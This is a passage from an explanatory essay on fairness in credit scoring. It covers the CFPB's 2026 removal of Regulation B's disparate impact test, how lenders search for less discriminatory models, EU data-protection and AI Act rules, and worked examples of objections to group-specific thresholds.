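Lenders do calculate this ratio, which they call the adverse impact ratio, but Black and colleagues found no agreed level at which it should trigger action.

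### How the disparate impact rules stand

Regulation B recognised disparate impact for almost fifty years under the name "effects test". A lender whose practice disproportionately harmed a protected group could break the law even without intending to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need which a less discriminatory alternative couldn't reasonably meet as well.

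The CFPB removed that test in a rule published on 22 April 2026. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. Regulation B now states that ECOA doesn't provide for the effects test, but disparate treatment remains unlawful.

The CFPB bases the change on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The CFPB says the old rule relied entirely on congressional reports, which in its view can't supply the wording it sees as missing from the statute.

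Opponents answer that the Supreme Court used the same phrase, "on the basis of", in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, adds that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded ECOA. The CFPB acknowledges that two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate impact claims and two more have assumed it does, but it gives those rulings little weight because they didn't closely analyse the statute's text.

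The rule therefore doesn't settle what the statute means. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims, and in 2024 it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. A borrower can still bring such a claim, but has to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, and its complaint didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the second suit as widening an ongoing legal battle.

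Other laws still cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so they remain available for mortgages and other housing-related loans. The housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but that wouldn't reverse the court's decision. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers may be able to rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections.

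The April rule also narrowed the clearest legal route to a lower threshold for one group. ECOA allows special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise have trouble getting credit. A bank could previously write a plan for a programme that served only women, for example, or only black borrowers. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. If they use another protected characteristic, they need evidence that each participant would have been refused credit because of it. NCLC says the new conditions don't apply to programmes run by non-profit organisations or authorised by law.

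The rules on disparate treatment may still apply when a decision doesn't use the group label. Regulation B covers neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people by group. A lender that used bias scores would find it hard to argue that its estimate of each person's group was not a deliberate proxy.

### What lenders do instead

Lenders mostly try to reduce gaps by changing the model or choosing a different one. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about this work before the CFPB changed its rule. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team.

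In a typical review, staff first remove protected characteristics and look for other features that could stand in for them. Some firms keep green, yellow and red lists showing which features a model may use. Models that directly affect customers, such as those that approve or price loans, then get a disparate impact test.

Firms define that test very differently. One compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate and treated a match as evidence of low risk. The example lender would pass because its scores are calibrated, even though its approval rates differ by 20 points between groups. A lawyer at another firm saw little value in statistical testing when a model used only ordinary credit data.

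If a model fails, the team may look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. Several considered this ineffective for complex models, where many features together can carry the same information. A few firms trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best.

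Other firms tolerated almost no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in a standard performance measure was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let models deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining them, yet refused to accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Executives usually made the final decision and could reject an alternative as too expensive.

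Group thresholds that achieve demographic parity reduce the example lender's accuracy by 1.4%. The more generous firms might accept a loss of that size from a new model, but the law would be a bigger obstacle for them than the lost accuracy.

Fear of disparate treatment claims also limits how firms search for fairer models. Many firms keep group data from the people who build their models. One engineer described a team that had to change a model without seeing the analysis of what was wrong with it. Another firm gave its modellers a tool that estimated disparity but limited how often they could use it, because using it enough times would indirectly reveal the group data. Lawyers were more comfortable when engineers used group data only to choose among finished models.

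Fair lending examinations, which regulators conduct whether or not anyone has complained, drove this work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said the firm wouldn't review its models without the legal risk. Even before it changed Regulation B, the CFPB had said it wouldn't pursue cases based only on statistical evidence. So lenders have less reason to search than they did when Black and colleagues interviewed them, especially for loans that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover.

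Cheaper searches could make up for some of that lost pressure. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing different types of model before fine-tuning any one of them. Most of the team works for the National Fair Housing Alliance, the plaintiff in the first lawsuit. They also report earlier work in which an in-processing method reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without losing accuracy. Such a method is attractive to a lender because applicants with the same score still get the same decision.

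### What EU law allows

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, prohibits institutions from processing data about race, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The ban doesn't cover sex or age, so a European bank can more easily check for a gap between women and men than between ethnic groups.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, added an exception in Article 10(5) that lets the provider of a high-risk system use these special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that judge people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide admission to education. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why the data was needed, and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

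These conditions suit pre-processing and in-processing better than group thresholds. A provider can retrain a model on the data and then delete the data, whereas threshold adjustment needs the group label of every new applicant. Article 10(5) also refers to providers, which are usually the companies that develop a system. A bank or college that buys scores and sets its own thresholds is normally a deployer.

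In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the provision with a new Article 4a, which would extend the exception to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. It also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. An institution that wants to rely on the exception therefore needs to check the current text and the date from which it applies.

Permission to process data does not include permission to discriminate. EU equality law prohibits less favourable treatment by race or sex in access to goods and services, with limited exceptions for positive action. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different prices, even though it required accurate statistics.

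Two employment cases suggest how the European Court of Justice might regard a fixed group threshold. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because employers could still take account of an individual man's circumstances. A group threshold that software applies automatically looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. A bank might have a better case if it used the threshold only to choose which applications a loan officer reviewed.

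### Equal scores, unequal decisions

The most direct moral objection to group thresholds is that people who are alike in every relevant way get different decisions. Under demographic parity, the example lender approves 200 applicants in group B who score 0.45 and refuses 100 in group A with the same score, although all of them have a 45% chance of repaying.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues express the principle behind this objection as a limit on how much predictions may differ:

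difference in predictions ≤ L × difference in relevant features

L is a constant, and the features exclude group. If two people differ only in group, the right-hand side is zero, so they must get the same prediction whatever the value of L. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also show that post-processing can't avoid the conflict, because an adjustment that removes a relationship between a model's predictions and group has to take group into account.

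One reply is that equal scores don't always mean equal merit. In Kamiran and colleagues' example, a woman with a merit of 0.53 gets a score of 0.48 because the records are biased. A lower threshold for women would treat equally qualified people alike, and a single threshold would be unfair. The same reasoning applies when a risk estimate is too low for one group of patients. But this argument requires evidence that the scores are wrong, and the example lender's scores are right in both groups.

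Another reply compares people by whether they would repay. The lender refuses 23.2% of the people in B who would repay, but only 9.6% of those in A. This reply has some force, because the people in B have done nothing to deserve a higher risk of refusal. However, the lender can't tell which applicants with a score of 0.45 would repay. To lend to the 90 people in B who would, it also has to lend to 110 who will default, while refusing 45 people in A who have the same score and would repay.

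Samad and colleagues describe the underlying disagreement as one between applying consistent procedures to individuals and distributing outcomes more fairly between groups, whose differences may reflect past discrimination. Whether someone accepts some inconsistency at the margin depends on whether they think lenders should help remedy that discrimination or leave it to governments. Better statistics can show how large the inconsistency is, but not which view is right.

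### Deciding by lottery

Group thresholds need a lottery when scores tie or when ROC curves don't meet at a suitable point, so people in the same group with the same score can be treated differently. Under equalised odds, the example lender approves about 20% of the applicants in A who score 0.45 and refuses the rest. It could give those it refuses no better explanation than bad luck. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision.

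Defenders can answer that a lottery gives people with equal claims an equal chance. Some governments and schools allocate visas or school places by lottery for that reason. An ordinary threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since it separates a person who scores 0.501 from one who scores 0.499, and the model can't reliably measure a difference that small.

This defence is strongest when the lottery involves only people near the threshold. It is much weaker when a tool ignores informative scores to make a group's predictions worse, as in Fairlearn's example, where 44.5% of Asian patients received a random prediction. Those patients didn't have equal claims to care, because their scores showed that some needed it more than others.

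Lotteries can also favor people who apply repeatedly. If the lender makes a new draw for every application, someone in A with a 20% chance each time who applies five times has a 67% chance of at least one approval. The lender can prevent this by drawing once for each person and keeping the result, but then an unlucky draw counts against the applicant in every later application.

### Levelling down

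Levelling down makes one group worse off without helping the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit made it a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell brought the objection to algorithmic fairness in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023).

The example lender can equalise true positive rates either by refusing about 167 of the 200 applicants in group A who score 0.55 or by approving about 169 of the 200 applicants in group B who score 0.45.

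| | Single threshold | Refuse more of A | Approve more of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (A / B) | 90.4% / 76.8% | 76.8% / 76.8% | 90.4% / 90.4% |
| Repayers approved | 1,040 | 948 | 1,116 |
| Defaulters approved | 360 | 285 | 453 |
| Correct decisions (of 2,000) | 1,445 | 1,428 | 1,428 |

The two options have almost the same accuracy, because accuracy gives equal weight to refusing someone who would have repaid and avoiding a default. But 168 more repayers get a loan under the second option.

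Most lenders choosing between these two options would make more money by levelling down, because a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs c. Refusing more of A changes profit by about 75c − 92, and approving more of B changes it by about 76 − 93c. These are equal when c is almost exactly 1, and refusing more of A is more profitable when c is higher.

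A constraint on each group's rate solves this problem:

new TPR(g) ≥ original TPR(g), for every group g

A's rate then has to stay at 90.4% or higher, so the lender can close the gap only by approving more people in B. The constraint is easy to add to the search for thresholds, and it makes the lender absorb any losses from closing the gap instead of rejecting more applicants in A.

Equalizing true positive rates can be expensive for the lender. When a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, levelling down reduces the lender's profit from 180 to 132. To raise B's true positive rate to A's instead, the lender would have to approve about 170 of B's applicants who score 0.7, at an average loss of 1.1 each, and would end with an overall loss of about 6. Closing only half of the gap this way would leave a profit of about 87. A lender that can't afford full equality could therefore choose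 a partial correction that harms nobody in A.

The constraint doesn't protect the new borrowers in B from the harm of defaulting. Of the 169 with a score of 0.45, about 93 would default.

The objection is also weaker when places are limited. If a hospital can contact only 300 patients, raising the threshold for one group frees places for another. The patients who lose a place have a complaint, but their loss lets the hospital contact other patients instead.

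### Open and hidden use of the group label

Many in-processing methods use group labels during training but not in the finished model. This appeals to lawyers because it seems to avoid treating people differently by group. Lipton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* that such a model can still learn to apply different standards to each group if other features reveal a person's group.

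If the features only partly reveal group membership, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with simulated hiring data in which women have less work experience and usually have longer hair. Hair length has no bearing on the job, but a model trained to narrow the gap between women and men learns to favour long hair, which helps some long-haired men and hurts some short-haired women.

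The example lender makes more mistakes with this indirect approach than it would with group labels. Suppose 80% of B and 20% of A attended certain schools, and that attendance doesn't help predict repayment once the score is known. A model that approves people from those schools with a score of 0.45 adds 160 people in B and 20 in A. The gap in approval rates falls from 20 points to 6, and the lender makes 18 fewer correct decisions. With group labels, it could reach the same gap by approving 140 people in B, with 14 fewer correct decisions. The indirect approach also leaves out 40 people in B only because they went to a different school.

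Lipton and colleagues conclude that institutions wanting to narrow a gap do better to use group thresholds openly, which lets everyone see who benefits and by how much. Their argument is strong against methods that rebuild the group label from irrelevant features. It is weaker when a search for less discriminatory alternatives finds a better measure of creditworthiness, because such a measure can narrow a gap by correcting mistakes about individuals.

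In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that the law doesn't forbid every explicit use of race, and that an algorithm may use it to decide how to interpret other information. For example, frequent changes of address might predict default in one group but not in another. A model that can't use the group label would apply the same penalty to both groups, making its predictions less accurate for the second.

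Hellman also argues that differences in error rates matter morally. In her view, calibration concerns what an institution should believe about a person, while error rates concern how it acts. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof of it.

Hellman's legal argument supports group thresholds less strongly than it supports using group membership to interpret an address history. Interpreting the history this way changes the estimate of a person's risk, whereas a group threshold can give different decisions to two people with the same estimated risk. Hellman accepts that group thresholds are harder to defend in law. Regulation B is stricter than her position, because it bars race and sex as variables in a credit score even when they would make the score more accurate.
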